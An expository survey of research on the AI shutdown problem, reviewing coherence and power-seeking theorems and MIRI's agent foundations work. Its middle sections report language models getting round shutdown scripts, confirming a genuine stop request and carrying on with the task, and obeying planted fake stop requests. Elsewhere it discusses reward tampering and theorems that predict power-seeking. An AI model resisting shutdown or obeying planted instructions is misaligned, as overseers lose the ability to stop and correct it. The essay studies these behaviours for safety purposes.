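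These results are encouraging because the models were trained only to choose randomly between lengths, yet they also became less willing to pay, as the theory predicted. But a neutral agent should never pay. A model that interfered 30% of the time would have about a 97% chance of interfering at least once in ten independent opportunities. Developers could make the model always take its most likely option, but it would then no longer make the random choices between lengths that it was trained to make.

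The controls also gave mixed results. Qwen behaved roughly as predicted, but Llama became reluctant to influence its shutdown even when doing so had no downside or improved its score for every length. It seems to have learned something cruder than neutrality. In an earlier version of the experiment, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer, and training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

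### Objections to neutrality

Thorstad objects that neutral agents will often do worse work. A neutral agent that can collect one coin before its normal shutdown, or a thousand by pressing a button that delays shutdown, still chooses between the two at random. The loss has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness does not capture this loss, because it compares an agent only with others that chose the same length of time before shutdown. They acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley has argued that neutral agents can be useful in that sense too, but the researchers have yet to test this.

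People would sometimes also want the agent to keep itself running. On the face of it, a neutral delivery robot wouldn't take a detour just to avoid being destroyed by a lorry, although it would have a reason to avoid damage that slowed its deliveries.

The problem of the cranes also comes back, because POST doesn't by itself stop an agent from creating other agents that resist shutdown. In the online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a defender of the proposal accepts this but says the easiest way for an agent to get help is to copy itself, and the copies would be neutral too. The agent also wouldn't give up anything to keep its new agents secret, so people would probably notice them. That makes the problem less serious than it was for utility indifference, but the assurance that people would probably notice is much weaker than the theorem about the agent itself.

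Perhaps the main worry is that making an agent robustly neutral could be as hard as aligning it. The researchers argue that it is easier because POST is simple and training can measure a run's length exactly. This holds on a grid, but a popular language model may run as thousands of copies at once, and its weights remain on disk when each copy stops, so somebody would have to decide what counts as the length of its run.

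### Safety goals that outrank the task

Another approach gives safety priority over all the agent's other goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) first proves that no single reward function can satisfy all of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every setting of a certain type. In these settings, the agent maximises a single stream of rewards. It has an off action, after which it receives no reward, and a way to tamper with its rewards so that every later one is more than twice the largest it could get without tampering.

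The result depends on the agent valuing rewards it gets by rewiring itself as much as rewards it earns legitimately. An agent that judged the future by its current goals might have no reason to rewire itself. The warning is still relevant to systems whose training rewards whatever produces a high score.

The paper's remedy is to keep separate scores for deferring to people, leaving the switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task. The weights are so far apart that no amount of success at a lower goal can make up for a failure at a higher one. For example, if obeying a stop request were worth 100 and perfect work 10, the agent would never disobey to finish. The paper proves that such an agent is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game where neither side sees everything. It also bounds the chance of a violation when the agent has learned its scores imperfectly,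 and extends the result to agents that create other agents. This is an advance on the 2015 paper because it addresses the cranes directly.

But for a language model, another trained network would probably have to supply the scores by judging whether the switch was accessible. The guarantee would then depend on that network's accuracy, as it would with a network trained to score deception.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas in a game where a person sends a robot instructions, including whether to shut down, and the robot can follow them, block its shutdown or cause it. The paper argues that a safe robot needs uncertainty, as in the off-switch game; incomplete preferences, as in Thornley's proposal; and non-Archimedean utilities, which means that some goals outrank others completely. Work on shutdown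 therefore seems to be converging on a set of requirements, but nobody has shown how to train a capable model that meets all of them.

### How language models respond to stop requests

Researchers experimenting on real models have mostly studied a simpler question. In a study that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown 88–95% of the time. Telling them to allow it cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that the behaviour disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained exactly how to comply. Much of the original resistance may therefore have been confusion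 about which instruction took priority.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models far more widely. It inserted a request to stop at ten points in each of 150 recorded programming sessions and worded the request in six ways, for 63,000 tests in total. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. They failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of tasks, 1.4% on another and 3.6% on a third, called Terminal-Bench. The table gives results for Terminal-Bench, including a smaller set of runs without the signature check. The last column covers runs in which the model read a file containing a planted fake request.

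| Model | Didn't stop, with signature check | Didn't stop, without signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

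The theorems leave out this problem of authority. They assume every button press is genuine, but any stranger can disable an agent that obeys every message telling it to stop. The off-switch game helps explain why most models complied more often when they could check whether a request was genuine. A request that might be fake is weak evidence of what the operator wants, much like a press from someone who is often wrong.

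It doesn't explain why some models confirmed the signature and carried on anyway. In the tests built from real developers' conversations, about 61% of the failures came after a successful check. Some of the stated reasons were mundane. When told to stop because it had used 95% of its budget, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Wording also mattered, as Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop in the same tests, compared with 6.1% of all requests. An agent with a settled preference about shutdown should behave more consistently.

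Low failure rates also don't refute Thornley's theorems. He is mainly concerned with agents that influence whether anyone presses the button, and these tests start after someone has decided to press it. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that talked its operator out of ever asking it to shut down would get a perfect score. They also tested only goals given in the models' instructions, and a model that had picked up its own goal in training might resist more.

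### From the idealised agent to a trained one

Utility indifference helps a developer very little, because it requires someone to write down the functions N and S, and a language model has no such functions to adjust. The off-switch game suggests keeping systems unsure of what people want and making them treat corrections as evidence. But it provides no method for giving a large network the right amount of uncertainty, or for checking whether the network has it.

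Thornley's proposal comes closest to a step-by-step method. He began with a theorem, chose which of its conditions to violate, and with his colleagues found a reward that trains agents to violate it and a way to measure the result. This doesn't require extracting a utility function from the weights, because the proposal defines preference only by the agent's choices. However, the training produces only approximate neutrality, and the theorem is about exact neutrality. No one has proved how much an agent that is 95% neutral would give up to avoid shutdown.

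Cullen and colleagues plan to test DReST on language-model agents in more realistic settings, including Terminal-Bench, and Biyani and colleagues suggest putting the shutdown mechanism where an agent can tamper with it. Thornley worked on both papers. Combining the two experiments, with a model capable enough to notice and disable the mechanism, would show whether neutrality holds up when the agent has something to gain from resisting shutdown.

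## Theorems about coherent choice and power-seeking

Since the late 2000s, some researchers have argued that capable AI systems will resist being switched off, whatever their goals. They expect a sufficiently capable agent to act as if it maximised expected utility, and nearly every such agent to want survival and power, because these help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the second idea instrumental convergence. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares it to driving, where people have all sorts of destinations but almost everyone has to stop for fuel sometimes.

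If theorems could establish this, we could predict something important about AI systems that nobody has built yet, without examining a single weight.

### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay £1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. It pays £1 to swap A for B, another £1 to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A. It now has A again but is £3 poorer, and a trader could repeat this until the agent had no money left. Philosophers call this a money pump.

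The agent's mistake was to have preferences that go round in a circle. Ruling out such circles is one of four conditions in a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem concerns lotteries, such as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, and requires an agent's preferences to be:

- complete: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent;
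- transitive: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C;
- continuous: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B, and another is worse;
- independent: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% is the same in both lotteries.

For any agent that meets these conditions, there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

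E[u(L)] > E[u(M)].

To find u, we give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome B in between, some lottery between the best and the worst is as good as B. If that lottery gives the best outcome a 70% chance, then u(B) = 0.7. Independence lets us replace each outcome in a complicated lottery with its matching lottery, until only the best and worst outcomes are left. For example, a lottery with an even chance of B or the best outcome is as good as one with an 85% chance of the best outcome and a 15% chance of the worst, because 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85. The same sum gives the original lottery's expected utility.

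The theorem doesn't require the agent to calculate utilities, and it doesn't restrict what the agent wants. Money pumps and capable agents aren't part of the theorem, so claims about them need a further argument.

### From capable to coherent

That argument, due mainly to Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, is usually called the coherence argument. In *Summary*, Harris breaks it into three claims: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what an expected utility maximiser will do. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose paper Harris is summarising, thinks the argument fails.

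One problem is continuity. Suppose an agent would pay a penny to avoid any risk of a particular disaster, whether the risk is 10% or one in a trillion. These preferences aren't continuous, because the agent would rather lose the penny than accept any lottery that includes the disaster. They may be odd, but they don't create a money pump, since the agent gets something it wants for its penny. Bales reports that money-pump arguments exist for the other three conditions but that nobody has found one for continuity.

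Thornley's objection is about completeness. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) points out that the theorems people usually cite don't show that an agent is exploitable unless it maximises expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem only implies that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility violates at least one of the four conditions. An agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. In the ice cream example from the shutdown problem, this rule would stop someone who had given up mint with chocolate chips from later accepting plain mint.

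One reader replied to *There are no coherence theorems* that the theorems are real and that Thornley would have to argue harder against completeness. Another defended Yudkowsky's looser use of the term in the comments, where it covers any result of the form "agents that don't defeat their own purposes in this way must be consistent in that way". LessWrong's index of the debate, *Coherence Arguments*, also lists an attempt by John Wentworth and David Lorell to prove a coherence theorem for a deliberately simple setting.

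Coherence theorems clearly exist on the looser definition. But the argument needs one that implies expected utility maximization, and Thornley's rule seems to block that. A little experimental evidence also supports him, since the neutral agents described earlier were better than ordinary ones at collecting the coins available to them.

Even a genuine money pump does no harm unless somebody exploits it. People also have inconsistent preferences, and they can still do work as complex as building aircraft. Training tends to remove inconsistencies that reduce a system's reward, but those that never come up in training don't affect reward. AI systems would have more reason to become coherent if they began trading with one another and looking for weaknesses to exploit, though only in the kinds of trade they actually encountered.

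The claim about prediction may be the weakest. In a 2018 essay, Rohin Shah, who also worked on the power-seeking theorem below, argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that assigns 1 to a lifetime of twitching and 0 to everything else. Even the agent in the money pump may be doing well by its own standards if it enjoys swapping. To predict an agent's behaviour, we need to know roughly what its goals are about.

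### Keeping options open

Another group of theorems is meant to predict how an agent will behave when almost nothing is known about its goals. The best known is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019).

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads only to outcome A, and the right door leads to a room where the agent can choose between B and C. We don't know the reward for any of the three outcomes, so we draw each reward independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so the right door is optimal two times in three.

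We can get the same answer by counting. There are six ways to assign any three different rewards, say 1, 2 and 3, to A, B and C. A gets the 3 in two of these, so the left door is optimal twice and the right door four times. Swapping the rewards of A and B turns every assignment that favours the left door into one that favours the right, so the right door must be optimal at least as often as the left. It is optimal more often because C adds further assignments in its favour.

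Turner and colleagues extend this to any environment with a finite number of states, where each action moves the agent to a new state, possibly at random, and the reward depends on the state. Consider two actions, a and a′. The symmetry condition is that the futures open to the agent after a contain a copy of those open after a′. That is, we can swap some states in pairs so that every possible future after a′ becomes a possible future after a. The agent must also have no other way to reach the states in those futures. Then for any reward function,

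(reassignments that make a optimal but not a′) ≥ (reassignments that make a′ optimal but not a),

where a reassignment keeps the same list of rewards but may give them to different states.

An agent that cares only about its average reward in the very long run need only compare the states or loops it could end up in. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, so most reassignments favour avoiding it. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while surviving leaves thousands of possible loops. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, although most of them are unrelated to the game's score.

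Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the average reward an optimal agent could get from that state onwards, across many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that can reach only A gets 1/2 on average, and one that can choose between B and C gets 2/3. But seeking power isn't always optimal. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest.

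### Random rewards and trained systems

The proof is correct, but it concerns optimal behaviour under reassigned rewards, and companies don't train AI systems by shuffling rewards at random. Turner and colleagues state that they haven't proved that a superintelligence would seek power. They conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

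Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends part of the theory to policies that fall slightly short of optimal, and a paper he wrote with Prasad Tadepalli covers many decision rules that aren't optimal at all. These extensions narrow the gap between the theory and real systems, none of which are optimal, but they don't establish how likely training is to produce each possible set of goals.

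That is the main complaint of Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He imagines having the chance to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four actions, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. But his upbringing made some of these assignments far more likely than others, so the count doesn't show that he is lucky not to be a criminal, or that adding more possible crimes would make him more dangerous. Thorstad expects that some assignments will also be far more likely than others for AI systems that have learned a good deal about morality from reasonably good training.

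His second objection is that the theorem's result depends on how we divide the world into states, and nobody knows the right way to do that for the real world. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so we could make agents safe just by telling them about it. If that seems absurd, because a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being off, then we also shouldn't infer much from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

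These objections show that we can't derive a probability from the counting argument, but they don't show that the probability is low. Thorstad's optimism depends on training going fairly well, and we can't determine from the theorem whether it will.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to account for training mathematically in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that an agent learns some goal that fits the rewards it received in training, and prove that it is likely to avoid shutdown the first time it faces that choice. In the doors example, training might fix the rewards behind the doors the agent has already tried, but not behind the new ones. This setting is more relevant, but they still assume that the agent has learned a goal and that goals which fit the training equally well are about equally likely.

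Turner has since become unhappy with how people use his result. In online comments in 2023, he wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, though he still stood by the paper with Tadepalli. He thought people were discussing optimal policies because they knew how to formalise them, even though trained policies were what mattered. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he had argued that reward works by strengthening whatever computations led to it. A system trained this way needn't end up wanting reward, just as a dog trained with treats needn't care only about treats. If he is right, knowing the reward function perfectly wouldn't be enough to work out what a trained system is trying to do.

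### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what would follow if we grant that an AI system's goals are random. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and represents her desires by giving each way the world could turn out a number, drawn independently from distributions that favour no outcome over another.

In a single decision between two options with different consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if the options are to go on calculating digits of π or to stop and use humanity's atoms for something else. Gallow finds that when Sia has more options or faces a series of decisions, she is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, keep her desires as they are, and give her more choices later.

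The bias against chance arises because averaging makes extreme values rarer. If the value of each outcome has a standard deviation of 1, so does the value of an option with a certain outcome, but the value of a coin toss between two outcomes has a standard deviation of only about 0.71. The certain option is therefore more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst.

The bias towards keeping her desires works like the doors. Suppose that if Sia keeps her desires, she can choose freely between two prizes, and if she changes them, she will take the first prize. This gives three possible outcomes, two of which are available only if she keeps her desires. If the outcomes' values are independent and identically distributed, keeping her desires is therefore best two times in three. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute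 even this item on Bostrom's list, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. Their argument is roughly that an agent that has dropped a goal no longer needs the means to it. That seems right once the goal is gone, but before then the agent can foresee, as Sia does, that dropping it would be bad for the goal.

Wanting more choices is also different from wanting to survive. In Gallow's example, Sia chooses between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she faces the same choice again. With at most five rounds, she has six plans, since she can take the safe option in any one of the rounds or never take it. Five of the six plans begin with her pulling the trigger, so if every plan is equally likely, she will probably play.

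One can reply that people worry about power as an early step in a plan, and that many of the best plans might begin with gaining power even if no whole plan is likelier than another. Replying to critics, Gallow accepts that Sia would be biased towards a step that many plans share, but says she would be biased against it if it made the future less predictable. He writes that he has "no idea which of these biases will win out."

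Gallow's result also depends heavily on his assumption that the values of different worlds are independent. Under this assumption, knowing how much Sia values a world with 1,001 paperclips doesn't help us predict how much she values one with 1,002, whereas the goals that people worry about have more structure than that. Gallow replies that anyone who objects should say which distribution they would use instead. This is fair, but it is hard to take reassurance from his result when he hasn't shown that real goals resemble Sia's.

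### When one option gives more power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) does not use the independence assumption. Tarsney assumes only that an agent maximises expected utility, that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes, and that we, being uncertain about its goals, rule none out and treat every outcome alike. He defines an agent's power as the set of lotteries over final outcomes that it could bring about.

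If one position gives a random agent every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that stays alive can always do nothing, which has much the same effect as being dead. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as it might for an agent with more money or computing power, the agent is almost certain to choose the position that offers it. This is because, whichever lottery the agent would have picked from the smaller set, the larger set contains another that moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The agent will even accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach that position.

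These results support the basic intuition behind instrumental convergence. But real choices usually involve giving something up, and then it may be impossible to say which option offers more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The table shows the expected utility of each option for two agents.

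| Agent's goals | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the single bad outcome, while the other wants a better chance of the single good one. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power can predict which option a random agent will prefer. To predict its choice between options like these, we have to know something about its goals.

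He thinks the theory is more informative about agents that could gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any expected utility maximiser would find that tempting. The theory predicts much less in a world more like today's, where even the most powerful people face rivals and have to give up a quiet life.

An AI system's power also needn't come at people's expense. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they asked for. In his sense, each has absolute power over the pizza. But people can't all have such power when they want different things and won't give way, which is the situation that worries people about AI.

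Another question is how much power an agent would seek. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, says a father needs some resources to look after his children, but more power isn't always better for him. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whose case for AI risk Svarc criticises, agree that an AI system might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, and that the exact force of these arguments is still under investigation.

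Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. The theorems don't establish that probability or any other, and someone who thinks alignment is likely to fail can reasonably worry without them.

### How coherent language models are

Researchers can test some of these assumptions on existing models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome. In more capable models, the fitted utilities predicted the choices better, and cycles like the one in the money pump were rarer. The value these models placed on a lottery was also closer to the average value of its outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. Nobody deliberately trained the models to have a utility function, so this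 is some evidence that coherence increases with capability.

The models' answers to short questions about imaginary choices are weaker evidence about what they would do, because answering such a question is very different from working on a task for hours. Averaging over both orders of the options could also make unreliable answers look coherent. For example, a model that always picks whichever option comes first will seem indifferent between the two.

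Behaviour on longer tasks looks less consistent. In the shutdown tests described earlier, whether Qwen stopped depended a good deal on how the request was worded. Cullen and colleagues needed fairly little training to remove two small models' strong preference for long runs, so developers can apparently make a preference incomplete quite easily.

In an informal test, Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models can recognise a badly specified goal, but it doesn't show whether a model would act on that understanding when it has something to gain.

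### Whether expected utility describes people

Much alignment research also uses expected utility to describe the people whose values AI systems should serve. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that in many cases people don't maximise expected utility even approximately, that rationality doesn't require them to, and that matching people's preferences is therefore the wrong target for alignment.

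One of their reasons is that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. Someone torn between careers in law and music may stay torn when the law firm offers an extra £100 a year, like the person choosing between ice creams. No utility function represents such preferences.

Preferences also leave out the reasons behind them. Two people may both prefer telling the truth to lying, one because she values honesty and the other because he is afraid of getting caught. Their choices could look identical until they face a situation in which nobody would find out about a lie.

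These points apply directly to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual method gives each answer x a score r(x), and assumes that a person will prefer x to y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))).

Suppose people split evenly between a blunt, honest answer and a kind, vague one. The two answers then get the same score, just as they would if everyone thought them equally good. If a typo in the kind answer is then corrected, training will rank that answer higher, though people might be as torn as before.

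Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant. The people the system affects would negotiate and agree on these standards. We similarly judge accountants by professional standards, without needing to know a client's utility function. But somebody would have to state the AI system's standards and settle conflicts between them, so this approach could also have a specification gap.

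*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) draws on biology to reach a similar view of people. Evolution gave humans a huge variety of separate drives, spread throughout the body, instead of a single utility function. The paper argues that having many values keeps intelligence adaptable in an unpredictable world, and that truly intelligent AI agents would need the same flexibility. The claim about humans is well supported, but the one about AI is more speculative, since engineers can build systems in ways that evolution couldn't.

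The best defence of expected utility is that a model can be useful without being exactly true. Bales suggests that we might keep the continuity condition because it makes the model easier to work with, as long as we remember that we have assumed it. Tarsney likewise points out that we can learn something about real games, which always end, from results about games that repeat forever. In a narrow setting, such as a robot choosing between two roads, a table of utilities may capture nearly everything people care about. Expected utility also makes definite predictions, which most of the alternatives do not.

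This is a good defence of using expected utility to predict behaviour, but a much weaker defence of using it as a target. By Goodhart's law, a powerful optimiser will tend to find the places where the approximation is wrong.

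## The agent foundations programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

*Corrigibility* was written mostly by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Theories of rational choice usually treat an agent as separate from the world it acts on, like a person playing a video game, and MIRI spent years looking for a theory without this assumption. Its researchers used proofs and thought experiments and rarely tested their ideas on an AI system, which makes their work the clearest example of alignment theory developed in isolation from experiments.

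Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000. According to MIRI, it first planned to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In 2013 its main work became agent foundations, the search for exact concepts of agency, reasoning and goals.

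### Why MIRI chose theory

Soares explained the approach in 2015, soon after he became MIRI's director. He suggested asking which parts of the alignment problem people couldn't solve even with unlimited computing power. He compared the problem to chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a big enough computer could play perfectly by following every line of play to its end. Nobody will ever build that computer, but practical chess programs grew out of the same idea. Soares argued that nobody could write the equivalent program for alignment, so faster computers alone wouldn't help.

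MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018) explains that the researchers pursued this work because they thought people had the wrong basic concepts for thinking about agents, and that developers who still had those concepts when they built very capable systems would be in a bad position. They also doubted that ordinary AI research would supply better ones, since trial and error can produce a mind that nobody understands, as evolution did with human brains. Contrary to a common misunderstanding, they weren't trying to fix particular failures and didn't expect anyone to write future AI systems in formal logic.

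### Agents inside the world they act on

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to explain the problem. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is much smaller than that world, so she can't store even one complete and accurate description of it. She is also made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can alter herself, and there may be copies of her.

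For agents like Alexei there is already a good theory, AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, and gives each program a starting weight of

2^(−ℓ),

where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits longer than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of its weight. AIXI drops the programs that conflict with what it observes and picks the actions with the highest expected reward under the rest. Under some assumptions, it does reasonably well in every computable environment. But no computer can run AIXI, so it can't be part of any of the environments it considers.

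Demski and Garrabrant want an equally clear theory of agents like Emmy, which they call embedded agents. They divide the subject into four connected problems:

- **Decision theory** is about what it means to choose the best action when the choice is just another fact about the world.
- **Embedded world-models** are models small enough to fit inside an agent. The truth is then outside everything the agent can consider, which undermines many of the usual guarantees about learning.
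- **Robust delegation** is about how an agent can create a smarter successor, or become one, without losing its original goals. Corrigibility belongs here.
- **Subsystem alignment** is about keeping an agent's parts from working against it. An agent that wants to save the world might create a helper to raise money, and the helper might suggest plans that destroy the world to make more.

In the decision problem, an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, and it looks for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", with x greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise.

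If the agent searches for proofs for long enough, it always takes the $5 instead of the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can prove that too. By a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955, anyone who can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. A proof of P therefore exists, so the agent finds it and takes the $5.

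Conditional probabilities don't solve the problem. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, the probability of any outcome given that it does is 0/0, which is undefined.

No company would build an agent like this, and people choose the $10 without difficulty. The example matters because it shows that nobody has a general account of what "would" means when an agent considers an action it will not take.

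### Logical induction

Another gap concerns uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. The laws of probability require a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is of 1 + 1 = 2. Real reasoners can't meet this standard, because they haven't had time to work out everything that follows from what they know.

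*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 30 cents means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 30%. Prices change daily while a slow theorem prover keeps publishing results.

The traders are computer programs that decide what to buy and sell based on the prices. A trader exploits the market if, in the outcomes that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out, its possible profit grows without limit while its possible loss never passes some fixed amount. The market is called a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

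Many other properties follow from this condition. Suppose, for example, that the market keeps pricing claims of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents, when about one digit in ten is a 7. A trader that buys 1,000 such shares pays $50 and collects about $100. If it waits for old bets to pay out before making many new ones, it can repeat this for ever at little risk. No trader can exploit a logical inductor this way, so its prices for far-off digits must approach 10 cents, assuming there is no quick way to predict the digits. The prices can do so long before the theorem prover has calculated those digits.

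A price also can't swing for ever between 40 and 60 cents, because a trader would earn 20 cents on every swing. It can't fall towards zero either, unless the sentence is refutable. A trader could buy one share at no more than 50 cents, another at no more than 25, another at no more than 12.5, and so on. The trader would spend at most $1 in total but accumulate an unlimited number of shares, all of which might still pay out.

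*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, lists twelve properties that people had wanted from this kind of reasoning, including good calibration, accurate knowledge of one's own beliefs, and trusting one's future beliefs more than one's present ones. The researchers designed logical inductors to have only two of the twelve, that a computer can run them and that efficient traders can't exploit them, and then proved that the other ten follow. One short definition is unlikely to produce that many wanted results by accident, so it probably captures something important about reasoning.

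The proof that logical inductors exist also provides an algorithm. The algorithm lists all the efficient traders, limits their losses, and combines them into one firm, with much less money for traders further down the list. Each day it looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, however the open questions turn out. For a single share, such a price always exists. The firm can't gain by buying at $1 or selling at $0. If it would buy at $0 and sell at $1, it does neither at some price in between, because the rules require its orders to change smoothly with the price. The algorithm limits the firm's gain on day n to 1/2ⁿ dollars, so its total gain stays below $1.

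This algorithm is far too slow to run in practice. It finds the right prices by trying one set after another, and checking a single set for 100 sentences may mean going through 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm also has no method for choosing what to reason about, and its good properties appear only in the long run.

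"Logical Induction" also proves that no program can calculate how long a provable sentence's price will take to settle near $1. Suppose a program could take any provable sentence and any level below $1, such as 99 cents, and name a day after which the price stays above that level. We could then find out whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking, for more and more levels, whether the price is too low after the named day. If the sentence is provable, we eventually find the proof. If it isn't, its price settles somewhere below $1, so we eventually find a level for which the price is too low. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can always decide what is provable.

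This result concerns all sentences at once, so a faster algorithm might still do well on the sentences people care about. For now, logical induction is the kind of target Soares described, a program for an imaginary computer. ARC's mechanistic estimates deal with a similar uncertainty about what a known computation will produce, but ARC wants an algorithm that competes with sampling on real networks.

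### Newcomb's problem

MIRI's best-known work on decisions begins with a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can see $1,000 in box A. Box B is closed. You may take both boxes or only box B. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99% of the time guessed what you would do, and put $1,000,000 in box B only if she expected you to leave box A behind. The average winnings are

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000,

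both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

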